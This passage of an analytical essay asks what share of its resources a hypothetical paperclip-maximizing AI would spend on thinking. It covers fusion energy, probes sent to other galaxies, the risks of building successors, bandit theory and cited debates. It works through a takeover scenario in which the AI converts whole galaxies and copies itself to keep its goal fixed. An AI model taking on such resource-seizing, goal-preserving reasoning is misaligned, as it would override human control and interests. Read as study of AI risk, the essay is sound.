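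The agent would have surplus energy even if it never mastered that process. If it couldn't make iron, it would have to use the iron that already exists, which is only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The hydrogen would then serve only as fuel, leaving hundreds of times more energy per clip. An agent that preferred the lightest possible clips might stop at lithium, the lightest metal, but fusion to lithium would still release 0.55 percent of the mass as energy.

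Some agents would have less energy to spare for thinking. One that started with an iron asteroid would get no fusion energy from it and would have to run on sunlight. An agent that counted clip-seconds might save fuel to maintain its clips for as long as possible, and every joule it spent on thinking would shorten that time.

Timing is also a problem, because fusion releases energy as the agent makes its material, but a better design is most useful before the agent has made anything. The agent can partly avoid this by fusing the hydrogen first, using the energy to think, and shaping the iron afterwards. By then it has committed to iron, so the thinking could no longer help it choose a better material.

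### What the agent would pay to reach other galaxies

Spacecraft would compete more seriously with thinking for energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send self-copying probes from the solar system to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart over 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors. The collectors power launchers that accelerate the probes, so each probe carries fuel only for braking at the far end. The part of the probe that makes copies, including its AI, weighs 30 grams.

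In the version with fusion rockets, each probe has a launch mass of 15 tonnes and travels at 80 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules, as much as the agent would get by fusing hydrogen into 1.1 billion one-gram clips. At that speed the probes can reach about 760 million galaxies. Launching two probes to each takes 1.37 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, less than it takes to pull Mercury apart. Allowing for losses in the collectors and launchers, the Sun emits enough energy in six hours for all the launches.

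While energy is this scarce, thinking and probes compete for it, and the formula for the thinking share applies with joules in place of clips. The number of galaxies the agent reaches is proportional to the energy it spends on launches, and the yield from each galaxy depends on how much it has thought. It should therefore spend ε joules on thinking for every joule it spends on probes, where ε is the elasticity of yield with respect to thinking.

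Probes would compete for energy only briefly. Once two probes are on their way to every reachable galaxy, another pair adds almost nothing, so the value of spending more energy on probes drops sharply. Heavier probes would delay this point. With a 500-tonne copying machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as a reasonable upper bound, the launches would take 11,400 years of sunlight.

Faster probes would put it off further, because a probe at 99 percent of the speed of light can reach 4.1 billion galaxies. If it braked with a fusion rocket, it would need a launch mass of 1.28 × 10<sup>12</sup> kilograms and would have about half the kinetic energy of the entire slower fleet. Sending one to each reachable galaxy would use all the Sun's output for about 240,000 years, even with perfect equipment. The Sun will shine for billions of years more, and it is one of about 250 billion stars in our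 galaxy. Probes might use most of the energy in the first few thousand years, but they seem unlikely to use most of the energy in a galaxy.

Nearly all the matter could therefore end up as clips while nearly all the energy released in the process went into thinking. Even an agent with an elasticity of a millionth would have a reason to think with energy that had no better use, because the formula compares the gain from thinking with the clips given up, and here the agent gives up almost none. Diminishing returns alone would not stop it, but it would stop when it expected to gain fewer clips than it would give up for the computers, or when it was certain that there was nothing left to find.

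### The mass of the computers

Computers use matter that could have been paperclips, but the agent can turn most of it into paperclips once it finishes thinking. The amount of matter in use at one time depends on how quickly the agent wants to think.

Suppose that a computer, including its cooling system, can handle a tenth of a watt per gram. If the agent spreads the energy from a one-gram clip over a billion years, it has 26 millionths of a watt to use, so it needs about a quarter of a milligram of computer for each clip. If it uses the same energy within a million years, it needs a quarter of a gram. The share of energy spent on thinking is the same in both cases, but the faster schedule ties up a thousand times as much matter in computers. Reversible processors would tie up still more, since they save energy by running slowly in large numbers.

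Storing knowledge takes very little matter. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, could hold 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits per gram. By the estimate they cite, one gram would hold about twenty times all the data in the human world. An agent could keep that much storage in every galaxy and make only negligibly fewer paperclips.

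In one online discussion of the thought experiment, a commenter suggested that the agent could avoid choosing between computers and paperclips by filling the universe with paperclip-shaped computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Somebody replied that computronium is probably a less efficient material for making paperclips than one that does no computing.

Even given this reply, if a clip that computes counts as a clip, thinking uses only the extra matter the clip needs in order to compute. That may be a lot, because each clip would need power, cooling and a connection to the others, and the smallest clip that can compute is probably larger than the smallest one that only has to be the right shape. If the plain version needs 1,000 atoms and the computing version needs a million, each computing clip uses matter that could have made 1,000 plain ones. If the smallest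 acceptable clip is a one-gram office clip, it may have plenty of room for circuits. The silicon in a large AI chip weighs about a gram, although it would snap if bent like steel wire.

Clip-shaped computers especially suit an agent that counts clip-seconds, because they add to its count while they work. An ordinary computer adds nothing until the agent dismantles it and makes clips from its matter. The agent could run clip-shaped computers very slowly for a very long time, which is also how reversible computers save the most energy. The same matter would then count as both thinking and product, so the two shares could add up to more than 100 percent.

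### The risk of building a smarter successor

Thinking more sometimes means building a smarter agent, which a paperclip maximizer might not trust. Two of the instrumental goals that Bostrom listed, improving one's cognition and keeping one's final goals unchanged, conflict here. If the new agent wanted something other than paperclips, the maximizer would have made the same mistake as the humans who built it, creating an agent smarter than itself with different goals.

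The economist Joshua Gans models this formally in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In his model, a more powerful agent can take everything a weaker one has. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on specialist AIs, each with a narrow goal of its own. A specialist in gaining power would soon become more powerful than the paperclip AI that switched it on, and it would use all the resources to gain still more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on.

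The paperclip AI in this model doesn't stop thinking, though. It switches on research AIs because they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. The model therefore gives it a reason to avoid one kind of successor, but not to spend less on research. The model also depends on research AIs staying harmless, which is questionable because an AI that is good enough at research might find out how to gain power.

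In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) thinks Gans's assumptions are contestable. He argues more broadly that any AI more capable than the one that built it could threaten its builder. If an AI's goal is to make as many clips as possible *itself*, and it gives its successor a copy of that goal, the successor will want to make the clips itself, and the two will compete for steel.

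Sharing a single goal might not be enough either, because an AI can learn to value something slightly different from what its training rewarded. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for making clips and learned to value bending metal into clips. Its successor, trained on the same rewards, might find that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would consider this a disaster. The first AI can't copy its learned goal to the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

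Salib expects AIs to gain three abilities in order: recognizing this danger, improving themselves, and making a successor safe. He therefore predicts that they will pause at roughly human level until they learn how to give a successor the right goal. Even a long pause could take up little of the time available to an agent with billions of years ahead of it, and the agent could spend the pause working on that problem.

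The most direct way to avoid the danger is for the agent to copy itself. An exact copy has the same goal, and the agent can check the copy bit by bit without understanding how the goal is stored. Salib objects that copies of an AI with a goal about itself would still be rivals. The objection is fair for AIs that learn from rewards for their own work, but it doesn't apply to a maximizer that counts every paperclip in the universe, whoever makes it. Salib concedes in a footnote that two AIs both credited with all the clips would have perfectly matching goals.

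He also warns that large groups can behave in ways that none of their members want, as corporations and governments sometimes do. An agent with millions of copies would have to guard against this, and the copies would use some of its computing energy to check one another. The agent could also run the same mind on faster hardware. Salib calls this relatively limited and low-risk, though he thinks a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities.

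Copies and faster hardware let the agent do more of the same kind of thinking. To build a smarter kind of mind, it would need some way to verify the successor's goal, perhaps a mathematical proof about the successor's design. Gans leaves open whether an AI could rewrite itself and still commit the result to its original goal. If it could, his model again predicts a paperclip AI that takes everything.

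The agent doesn't need to verify a successor's goals perfectly. Suppose that a successor would multiply the final number of clips by *g*, but has a probability *q* of wanting something else and making none. Building it is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*g* is greater than 1, so the agent should accept any risk below 1 − 1/*g*, the same fraction that it should be willing to spend on a breakthrough of that size. For a successor that would make a thousand times as many clips, it should accept a 99.8 percent chance of losing everything. For one that would add a millionth, it should refuse unless the risk is below about one in a million.

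An agent with only small improvements left to find would therefore need to be extremely sure of a new mind before switching it on. The agent could keep thinking with copies of itself long after it stopped trying to build smarter minds.

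## The case for designing first and then repeating the design

A paperclip maximizer with energy to spare would keep thinking for as long as it expected to find something useful. The argument for front-loading, or doing most of the thinking early and then repeating the result, is that the agent would soon run short of useful things to find. It has to discover a design only once, however many paperclips it makes with it, and the earlier it does so, the more material it can apply the design to. The remaining improvements get smaller or harder to find, until the next one isn't worth looking for. From then on, the agent repeats the best method it has.

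### Paying for a design once

Making paperclips from hydrogen releases energy, and a one-time design effort could use a tiny fraction of it. Suppose the agent needs a million years of human-level thinking to design a very good paperclip factory. On the AI chips of 2026, that would take the energy released in making about 385 kilograms of clips. If the agent then turned a mass equal to the Earth's into clips, the design work would have used less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of the energy released. Copying the design would take even less. At the density that Armstrong and Sandberg give for diamond memory, a blueprint of 10<sup>15</sup> bits would weigh 20 billionths of a gram.

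Omohundro used similar reasoning in 2008 to explain why AI systems would want to improve themselves. Some changes to a system's software or hardware help it reach its goals more effectively for the rest of its existence, so the benefits can be huge. In 2013, he described discovering an improvement and putting it into effect as one-time uses of resources. That is true of his example, a single chess-playing robot. A paperclip maximizer with a billion factories would also need to discover an improvement only once, but it would have to rebuild every factory to benefit fully. This gives it another reason to finish the design before building many factories.

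By the marginal rule, an agent with 100 units of material should give up to 9.1 units for a design that raises its yield by 10 percent. With only 10 units left, it should give up at most 0.9 for the same design.

But none of this shows that the agent would spend only a little on thinking. Suppose that every unit spent on thinking raised the yield by another 10 percent, without end. The agent would keep thinking as long as it had more than 11 units left. (At 11 units, the gain from a higher yield would exactly offset the loss of a unit.) It would therefore design first and then repeat the design, as the argument predicts, but it would spend 89 of its 100 units on thinking. It would convert the last 11 into clips with a method almost 5,000 times better than the one it started with.

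So the small share has to come from diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the agent's process wastes half of its material, and that each 10<sup>30</sup> units of thinking halve whatever waste is left. With an endowment of 10<sup>50</sup> units, the first halving saves a quarter of everything the agent has. After about 65 halvings, another would use more than it saved. By then the agent would have spent less than a billionth of a billionth of its endowment on thinking. If the endowment were a thousand times larger, only about ten more halvings would be worthwhile.

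### Yudkowsky's account

Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* is mostly about people and uses the paperclip maximizer as a contrast. He ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities that matter most for a good future. He expects some readers to think that boredom is universal. They might say that any rational agent has to choose between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one, so it will sometimes get bored with its method and explore.

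Yudkowsky replies that boredom is only one way of exploring, and not the most efficient one. Evolution gave it to humans because exploring was useful, but humans now want a steady supply of new experiences for their own sake. An agent that wants only paperclips would explore only when it expected exploring to produce more paperclips. He argues that without a built-in taste for novelty, trying something new will usually have a lower expected value than using the best method found so far. He adds that the agent may not need to explore by trial at all if abstract thinking is more efficient.

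He therefore expects the agent to search hard at first and then gradually turn to production. The early effort prepares it to work efficiently for the rest of time, and it might not start making clips until it has spent a long period harvesting. At every point it uses the most efficient method it has found, even if it has used that method many times before.

Yudkowsky also wonders whether people become more tolerant of repetition as they age because they have less time left in which to use a discovery. An agent running out of material would likewise gain less from a discovery and so tolerate more repetition. The agent with 100 units would be willing to use ten times as much material to find its new design at the start as it would with 10 units left, even if the search were no harder later.

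The essay gives no figures, and it assumes diminishing returns without arguing for them. It also assumes that thinking and making compete for the same resources, but they may not compete for energy if fusion leaves the agent with a surplus.

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that Yudkowsky's agent stops exploring only because it has exhausted the space of possible designs. The commenter thought that an efficient optimizer that had explored very little of that space would avoid revisiting designs it had already tried, and that boredom amounts to this avoidance. Yudkowsky later maintained that the best trade-off between exploring and exploiting leads to a future that people would find boring and worthless. The commenter complained that Yudkowsky had given little argument for this.

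The commenter is right that rationality alone doesn't determine how long an agent explores. A large unexplored space will keep it exploring only if the space contains designs that are enough better to justify the search and the agent can find them. There are far more ways to arrange a trillion atoms than anyone could ever test, but nearly all of them are useless as paperclip factories.

### Exploring and exploiting

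The standard model of this choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several slot machines that pay out at different rates and doesn't know which is best. On each play, the gambler can either exploit the machine that looks best so far or explore another that might be better.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, posed the problem for a fixed number of options, such as medical treatments or manufacturing processes. Each option gives random results that depend on an unknown parameter. They asked how to choose among the options, one trial at a time, so that the total result would be as large as possible in the long run. They found that a rule which does well whatever the unknown parameters are has to try each inferior option about

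$$m\approx\frac{\ln n}{D}$$

times in *n* trials, and that some rules do no worse than this. *D* measures how much an average trial of the inferior option reveals about its being inferior. If the option succeeds with probability *p* and the best one with probability *q*, then

$$D=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The logarithm appears because the agent's chance of wrongly dismissing the better machine falls exponentially with the number of trials. If it made this mistake, it would lose something on every later attempt, so its total loss would be proportional to *n*. It therefore needs to reduce the chance of the mistake to about 1 in *n*. Each trial of the worse machine multiplies that chance by roughly *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>, so the chance reaches 1 in *n* after about (ln *n*)/*D* trials.

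Suppose a paperclip maximizer has two machines. One makes a good clip on 60 percent of attempts and the other on 50 percent, but the agent doesn't know which is which. *D* is 0.0204, so each trial of the worse machine reduces the chance of a mistake by about 2 percent, and the agent has to use that machine about 49 × ln *n* times. Each use yields a tenth of a clip less, on average, than using the better machine.

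| Attempts | Uses of the worse machine | Share of attempts | Clips lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 451 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 677 | 0.07% | 68 |
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 1,015 | 0.0001% | 102 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 1,354 | 0.0000001% | 135 |

The formula is a long-run approximation, so the first row is rough. The agent keeps testing the worse machine indefinitely, but only about 340 times between its millionth attempt and its billionth.

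One family of rules achieves this by scoring each machine by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The agent always uses the machine with the highest score. A machine's bonus shrinks each time the agent uses it and grows very slowly while the agent uses other machines. Later researchers showed that simple rules of this type keep the loss logarithmic at every stage, not just in the long run.

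If the machines are nearly equal, the agent takes much longer to tell them apart. If they succeed on 60 percent and 59.9 percent of attempts, it has to use the worse one about 480,000 × ln *n* times. With only a million attempts, it would never find out which was better, but choosing wrongly would lose it at most about 1,000 clips. With 10<sup>12</sup> attempts, it would use the worse machine about 13 million times, or about 0.001 percent of the total.

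### How far the bandit result carries over

Lai and Robbins's result depends on a fixed number of options with constant success rates. If the machines' reliability changed every 10,000 attempts and the agent had to start learning again each time, it would keep spending about 4.5 percent of its attempts on the worse machine. An agent in a changing world therefore always has a reason to explore. The laws of physics presumably don't change, but the agent's surroundings do, and a method that works on asteroids might fail near a neutron star. Still, there are only so many kinds of place to make paperclips, and the agent would meet most of them long before it finished.

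Cesa-Bianchi's *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* surveys rules that assume nothing about where the rewards come from. Their guarantees hold for any sequence of rewards, even one that an opponent has chosen. The standard guarantee is a loss that grows roughly as the square root of the number of trials. After 10<sup>12</sup> trials, that is on the order of a million trials' worth of reward, which is much more than the logarithmic loss but still a tiny share of the total. However, the guarantee only compares the agent with one that picked the single best option and stuck with it, so the agent may not keep up if the best option keeps changing.

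The number of options isn't fixed either, because the agent can invent new machines. With a finite list, each extra machine adds a small logarithmic loss. With an endless supply of untested designs, the agent has to decide how many to try, which is the random search behind the yield curves. If quality has a maximum, as on the ceiling curve, the share of attempts that go to testing also shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If there is no maximum and better designs get rarer slowly enough, as on the power curve, the share doesn't shrink.

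The bandit model therefore supports Yudkowsky's view if the agent is choosing among methods it already has, or if good designs run out. The model can't show that they run out, because that depends on the designs themselves.

A trial in the bandit model also differs somewhat from thinking. Even the worse of the two machines makes a good clip half the time, so the agent loses little by exploring, whereas a computer makes no clips while it searches for new designs. But an agent that understood materials well might work out that the second machine was worse without using it.

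### Greenblatt and Barnett on computing for production

A more recent exchange raises the question of how much computing an advanced civilization would use to make production efficient. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argued that economic efficiency would largely determine what kinds of AI such a civilization used to produce goods and services. He expected this whether or not the AIs shared human preferences.

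Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he expected only a tiny fraction of the available computation to go towards optimizing economic production, again whether or not the AIs shared human preferences. He reasoned that computing can serve an agent's goals directly. An agent that wants certain kinds of minds or experiences to exist can use its computers to create them, and Greenblatt expected it to get far more of what it wanted per unit of computing this way than as a by-product of factory work. He thought optimization is so powerful that people who want something will mostly get it by trying to make that thing.

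Barnett replied that he had worded part of his post badly and hadn't meant that most of the value in the future would come from AIs working to produce goods. But he rejected Greenblatt's distinction between consumption and other uses of computing, arguing that someone who uses a computer to create the experiences they want is also consuming. Greenblatt had given no calculation for his estimate of how much computing production would need, and Barnett didn't offer a different estimate.

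It isn't obvious how much of this applies to a paperclip maximizer. Greenblatt's fraction is small partly because there is so much other computing, which is valuable in itself to whoever runs it. A paperclip maximizer would think only in order to make more paperclips, so all of its computation would serve production. The relevant fraction is the share of its matter and energy that it would use for that computation.

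The two cases also differ in what the agent gives up by continuing to design. Suppose that production is already at 99.9 percent of its best possible efficiency. An agent that wants to run simulated minds would probably switch its computers to that. A paperclip maximizer with surplus energy would have no better use for it, so it might keep looking for the last 0.1 percent. If Greenblatt is right that a little computing makes production nearly as efficient as it can be, that supports the premise that designing is a fairly small job, but it doesn't show that the maximizer would stop when the job was nearly done.

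### Training once and answering many times

Present AI systems also take resources once to train and more each time they are used. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, then runs the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. Developers call the second step serving or inference.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to running models for users. The final training runs of the models that OpenAI released accounted for only a minority of the $5 billion. Most of the rest went to experiments and to models that it didn't release. More than two thirds of the computing budget therefore went to finding a good design.

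A developer can also use more computing in training and less when the program runs, or the reverse. Andy Jones (2021) trained programs to play the board game Hex, where a program can improve its moves by training more or by searching more possible moves during the game. He found that a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much computing during play to play equally well.

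The best split follows from the marginal rule. If *T* is the computing spent on training, the computing needed for each game is proportional to *T*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *a* = log<sub>10</sub> 15 ≈ 1.18. The total for *N* games is

$$T+N\,c\,T^{-a}$$

where *c* is a constant. This is smallest when the developer spends *a* times as much on training as on all the games together. Training then takes *a*/(1 + *a*), or 54 percent, of the total. It takes 54 percent whether the program plays a thousand games or a trillion, because a developer who expects more games should train the program more.

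More training can replace search only up to a point, because a program must evaluate each position at least once. Suppose a program reaches this minimum after a million units of training compute, and each game then uses one unit. Training takes half of the total if the program plays a million games, and 0.1 percent if it plays a billion. So training's share does shrink to almost nothing with enough use, once the developer can no longer reduce the compute each use takes.

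The same would be true of a paperclip maximizer, which can't use less matter per clip than the smallest acceptable clip contains. We can't infer from OpenAI's budget how soon the maximizer would get close to that minimum. OpenAI was nowhere near any such limit in 2024, and both sides would expect an agent to spend a large share of its resources on research at the start of its history. Yudkowsky predicts that the share will fall later, and we can't test that prediction with a few years of company accounts.

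An AI developer also gets much less use out of each design. A rival can make a model obsolete within months, so the developer has to keep paying for new ones to keep its customers. A maximizer without rivals could use a good factory design for billions of years, which justifies far more design work in total, though that work could take a much smaller share of its resources. Answering a customer's question also often counts as thinking, so a company that sells answers has to keep thinking for as long as it has customers, whereas a paperclip needs no more thought once it is made.

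## The case that better methods never stop paying

A maximizer would spend a small share of its resources on thinking only if worthwhile improvements ran out while it still had most of those resources left. There are four main reasons to doubt that they would run out so early. Even minute improvements are valuable when resources are so vast, some problems have no end, and a tiny chance of an enormous discovery may be worth pursuing. Making paperclips on a cosmic scale might also need a varied and inventive civilization.

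### Tiny improvements on a huge endowment

Suppose a maximizer with 10<sup>50</sup> units could raise its yield by one part in 10<sup>20</sup>. A factory making a billion paperclips a second would have to run for about 3,000 years before this improvement gave it one extra clip. But over the whole endowment the improvement is worth 10<sup>30</sup> units, so the maximizer should be willing to spend up to that much to find it. If the units are atoms of the Earth, 10<sup>30</sup> of them weigh about 45 tonnes. A maximizer with 10<sup>70</sup> units could spend as many atoms as the Earth contains on the same improvement.

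So no improvement is too small to look for if the endowment is large enough. But 45 tonnes is also one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the Earth. An improvement can justify using a share of the endowment about equal to the improvement itself, however large the endowment is.

Many small improvements might still add up to a large share. The limit for a single breakthrough, a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of what the agent has left, also applies to any series of improvements that together multiply the yield by *g*, as long as the agent never pays more for an improvement than it is worth. To justify spending half, the agent would need about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> improvements of one part in 10<sup>20</sup>. If the agent is already within one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the best possible yield, it can't justify spending more than 45 tonnes of the Earth on all further improvements together, even if there are infinitely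 many. (The limit applies on average, since an agent can always be unlucky and pay for a search that fails.)

Scale alone therefore justifies searching for better methods forever, but not using a large share of the matter to do it. The case for using a large share of the energy is stronger. Making clips from hydrogen gives the agent surplus energy that it can't turn into more clips. Using all of that energy to think over a billion years takes about a quarter of a milligram of computer per one-gram clip. If the agent later recovers all but a millionth of each computer, it loses only 2.5 parts in ten billion of its clips. It should use all the surplus for thinking if it expects a billion years of thought to raise the yield by more than that.

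An improvement of one part in 10<sup>20</sup> is far too small to make up for even these losses. But 2.5 parts in ten billion is also tiny, and the agent might expect gains of that size long after a human engineer would have considered the design finished. It could use most of its energy for thinking during that time.

### Using thought to improve thought

Large gains would be more likely if the agent could use its thinking to become a better thinker. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the gains from this "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI puts computing power or better algorithms into cognitive work that produces larger, faster or better-designed minds. He asks how quickly a self-improving AI would grow, and doesn't discuss how a paperclip maximizer should divide its resources.

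Yudkowsky compares the problem to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When *k* rose just above 1, to 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asks whether an improvement in intelligence would likewise lead to a further improvement at least as large, and describes three possible answers.

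In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Performance on most interesting computing tasks grows only logarithmically with computing power, so an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gains only log *w*. Reinvesting that gain raises it only slightly, to log(*w* + log *w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain rises from 6.908 to 6.915, using natural logarithms, and a third round leaves it unchanged to three decimal places.

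In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. The evidence is the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested their discoveries. Yudkowsky defends the "intelligence explosion", in which *k* is well above 1. He argues that humans made compounding gains from inventions such as agriculture and science without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do both. Human evolution also didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

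Yudkowsky treats the size of these returns as an open problem. He writes that researchers don't understand well how hard it is to improve a general AI, and he wants each side to write down its return curve so that historical evidence could refute it.

Even a firm answer wouldn't settle the thinking share, because better thinking gives the agent more to gain from each unit but also lets it finish sooner. Suppose that reinvestment lets *n* units of resources do as much useful thinking as *n*<sup>2</sup> units would have done without it. With an endowment of 10<sup>50</sup> units, the marginal rule then gives these shares:

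| Yield from useful thinking *m* | Share without reinvestment | Share with reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as *m*<sup>0.1</sup> | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Grows as ln *m* | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| Is 1 − 1/*m* | 10<sup>−25</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−34</sup> |

An agent that gets better at thinking should think more if there is always more to find. If the yield has a ceiling, the agent gets close to it with fewer resources and stops earlier. On the logarithmic curve, reinvestment doubles the yield at every *n*, so the best *n* doesn't change. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce a very intelligent maximizer that uses almost none of its resources for thinking.

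### Undecidable problems and perfect play

In an online discussion, a commenter argued that an optimal maximizer will always have interesting mathematics left to do if any undecidable problem matters for filling the universe with paperclips. A problem is undecidable if no single program can give the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop.

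Another commenter replied that a problem isn't worth solving just because it exists. Nobody can solve an undecidable problem in general, so its importance depends on how often particular cases come up in practice, and an engineer can usually find a way around those. The commenter also said that perfect play in games tends to be simple or baffling. When a Go professional crushes a weak opponent, the final board is a dull, regular grid of stones. Chess programs can look up the perfect move in endgames with few pieces, but the moves often follow no principle a human can recognize. As players get better, the number of strategies they use first grows and then shrinks, because only a few work against near-perfect opponents.

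The first commenter expected a paperclip maximizer to look more like a tool-assisted speedrun, in which someone uses software to find the fastest way through a video game. These runs can be very inventive, and the commenter enjoys watching them. The second commenter objected that in many of them a character stands still, twitching, for half a minute and then jumps straight to the victory screen. Even *Elden Ring*, a game designed to challenge expert players for hours, took less than seven minutes with the right glitch. Finding such a route may be fascinating, but every later run repeats it unless the game changes. Companies can fix glitches to keep their games interesting, but the laws of physics don't change.

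The first commenter partly conceded and suggested sorting games by whether perfect play is interesting. Tic-tac-toe would be boring, while the interesting games would include Busy Beaver, in which a player looks for the program of a given size that runs longest before stopping. No general method can find the winning program for every size.

Paperclip-making doesn't seem to be much like the Busy Beaver game. Although no program can tell for every possible factory controller whether it will *ever* get stuck, a program can check whether a controller will get stuck within its first trillion trillion steps by running it for that long. The agent has a finite amount of free energy, so its factories will perform only finitely many steps, apart from any that are perfectly reversible. There are also only finitely many ways to arrange a given number of atoms, if the agent needs to place them only to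 some fixed precision. The agent could therefore in principle find the best factory of any given size by testing them all.

In practice, the agent could never come close to testing every design, even though no undecidable problem prevents it. A chain of just 1,000 parts, each of one of two types, has about 10<sup>301</sup> possible arrangements. Fusing an Earth's mass of hydrogen into iron releases only enough energy for about 10<sup>60</sup> bit erasures at Landauer's minimum.

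Some large problems have good approximate answers. Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the shortest route through a long list of places, but computer scientists have found a route through about 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities that is provably within 0.05 percent of the shortest. If a maximizer's transport network worked like this, finding the perfect route could save it at most 0.05 percent of its transport energy.

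For other problems, even a nearly optimal answer is hard to find. Suppose you know which guests at a very large party know one another, and you want to find the largest group in which everybody knows everybody else. Computer scientists have shown that no efficient method can reliably get close to the best answer, unless a widely believed conjecture about computing is false. If designing a paperclip factory were like this, an agent might keep finding much better designs for as long as it looked. But these results are about the hardest possible cases, and a maximizer can choose a simple design whose best version is easier to find, as engineers often do when they build from standard parts.

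The commenter who made the argument about mathematics also wrote *The Last Paperclip* to try to make the best case that a superintelligent AI would at least be interesting. In the story, the question of which probe design is best has no answer. Parts of the maximizer in different regions of space settle on different designs and sometimes fight what amount to religious wars over them, but they never let the fights threaten paperclip production.

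A maximizer probably has little reason to fight over which design to use. If two designs are so close that a superintelligence can't tell which is better, choosing the wrong one loses very little. If they differ a lot, it can test them. Two regions that share a goal could also keep different designs.

The story is more convincing about the value of thinking early on. Shortly after escaping from the solar system, the AI realizes its plan has only a 4 percent chance of success. It turns 75 percent of its ship into computers and thinks for a year, which raises the chance to 83 percent. This multiplies the expected number of paperclips by nearly 21, enough to justify using up as much as 95 percent of its resources. Later, the individual probes need only about human intelligence, because "making paperclips wasn't terribly hard". They can't be much simpler, since space is dangerous and orders from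 elsewhere take too long to arrive. The main danger is a rival AI, and the writer said in the discussion that a maximizer surrounded by intelligent rivals would have to stay intelligent.

### A small chance of new physics

Suppose instead that the maximizer has no rivals and is almost sure its design is the best that physics allows. If it values clips linearly, a one-in-a-million chance that undiscovered physics would let it make a million times as many is still worth spending up to about half of its resources to pursue.

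The agent won't necessarily spend that much on the search, though, because each failure makes the discovery less likely. Suppose a research project uses 0.1 percent of what the agent has left and, if the discovery is possible, has a 50 percent chance of making it. Each failed project then roughly halves the probability that the discovery is possible.

| Failed projects so far | Chance that the discovery is possible | Expected gain in clips from the next project |
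|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 million | 6.3% |
| 6 | 1 in 64 million | 0.78% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 million | 0.20% |
| 9 | 1 in 512 million | 0.098% |

The agent should stop after nine failures, having used 0.9 percent of its resources, because the tenth project would use slightly more than the agent could expect to gain from it. The research was well worth trying despite its low chance of success, but the agent could soon tell that it had probably failed.

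The result is very different if the agent has no idea how hard the discovery would be. It might then think that each tenfold increase in total effort has the same small chance δ of success, whether the effort goes from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>11</sup> units or from 10<sup>48</sup> to 10<sup>49</sup>. If the discovery would multiply the yield by *g*, the marginal rule gives

$$\frac{n}{N-n}=\frac{\delta\,(g-1)}{\ln 10}$$

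This has the same form as the rule for a constant elasticity of yield, so the share spent on the search doesn't shrink as the endowment grows. If δ is one in a million and *g* is a million, the right-hand side is 0.43, and the agent should spend 30 percent. With 10<sup>50</sup> units there are about 50 tenfold increases, so the whole search has about one chance in 20,000 of succeeding. If it fails, the agent makes 30 percent fewer paperclips.

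An agent that counts only expected clips would take that gamble, though a person might call it terrible. This seems to be the strongest case for spending a large share of matter and energy on thinking, since it holds even if the agent is nearly certain there's nothing left to find.

The agent would have hardly any evidence for the numbers this argument depends on. If δ were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the share would fall from 30 percent to 0.04 percent. And if the agent had spent a million years testing its theories at every energy it could reach and found no discrepancy, it would have less reason to believe that the next tenfold increase in effort was as promising as the last. Its estimate of the chance of success per tenfold increase would then fall as it went on, and so would the best share.

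The expected number of clips may also have no finite value. Suppose the agent sees one chance in 10 of a discovery that multiplies its output by 100, one chance in 100 of one that multiplies it by 10,000, and so on without limit. Each possibility adds more to the total than the one before, so the total is infinite. If every plan has some chance of leading to these discoveries, every plan has an infinite expected value, and the agent can no longer use its goal to choose between them. A firm limit on how many clips are physically possible would prevent this, but it would also rule out the largest discoveries, which are the ones that make the search worthwhile.

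A successful search could also end the need for thinking. In the discussion about games, the writer of the story conceded that a maximizer would be much less interesting if space turned out to be a false vacuum, a hypothetical state that could collapse into a more stable one with different physical laws. The agent might then be able to trigger a collapse that spread at nearly the speed of light and left space packed with paperclips.

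### A rich world as a by-product

Arun thinks making paperclips would create a rich world even though the goal is barren. The machines would need huge amounts of steel, so they would have to develop mining, space travel, new sources of energy and enough intelligence to coordinate it all. He suggests they might even need play and art to sustain creative thought. He points to evolution, which selected only for replication and still produced science, friendship and music.

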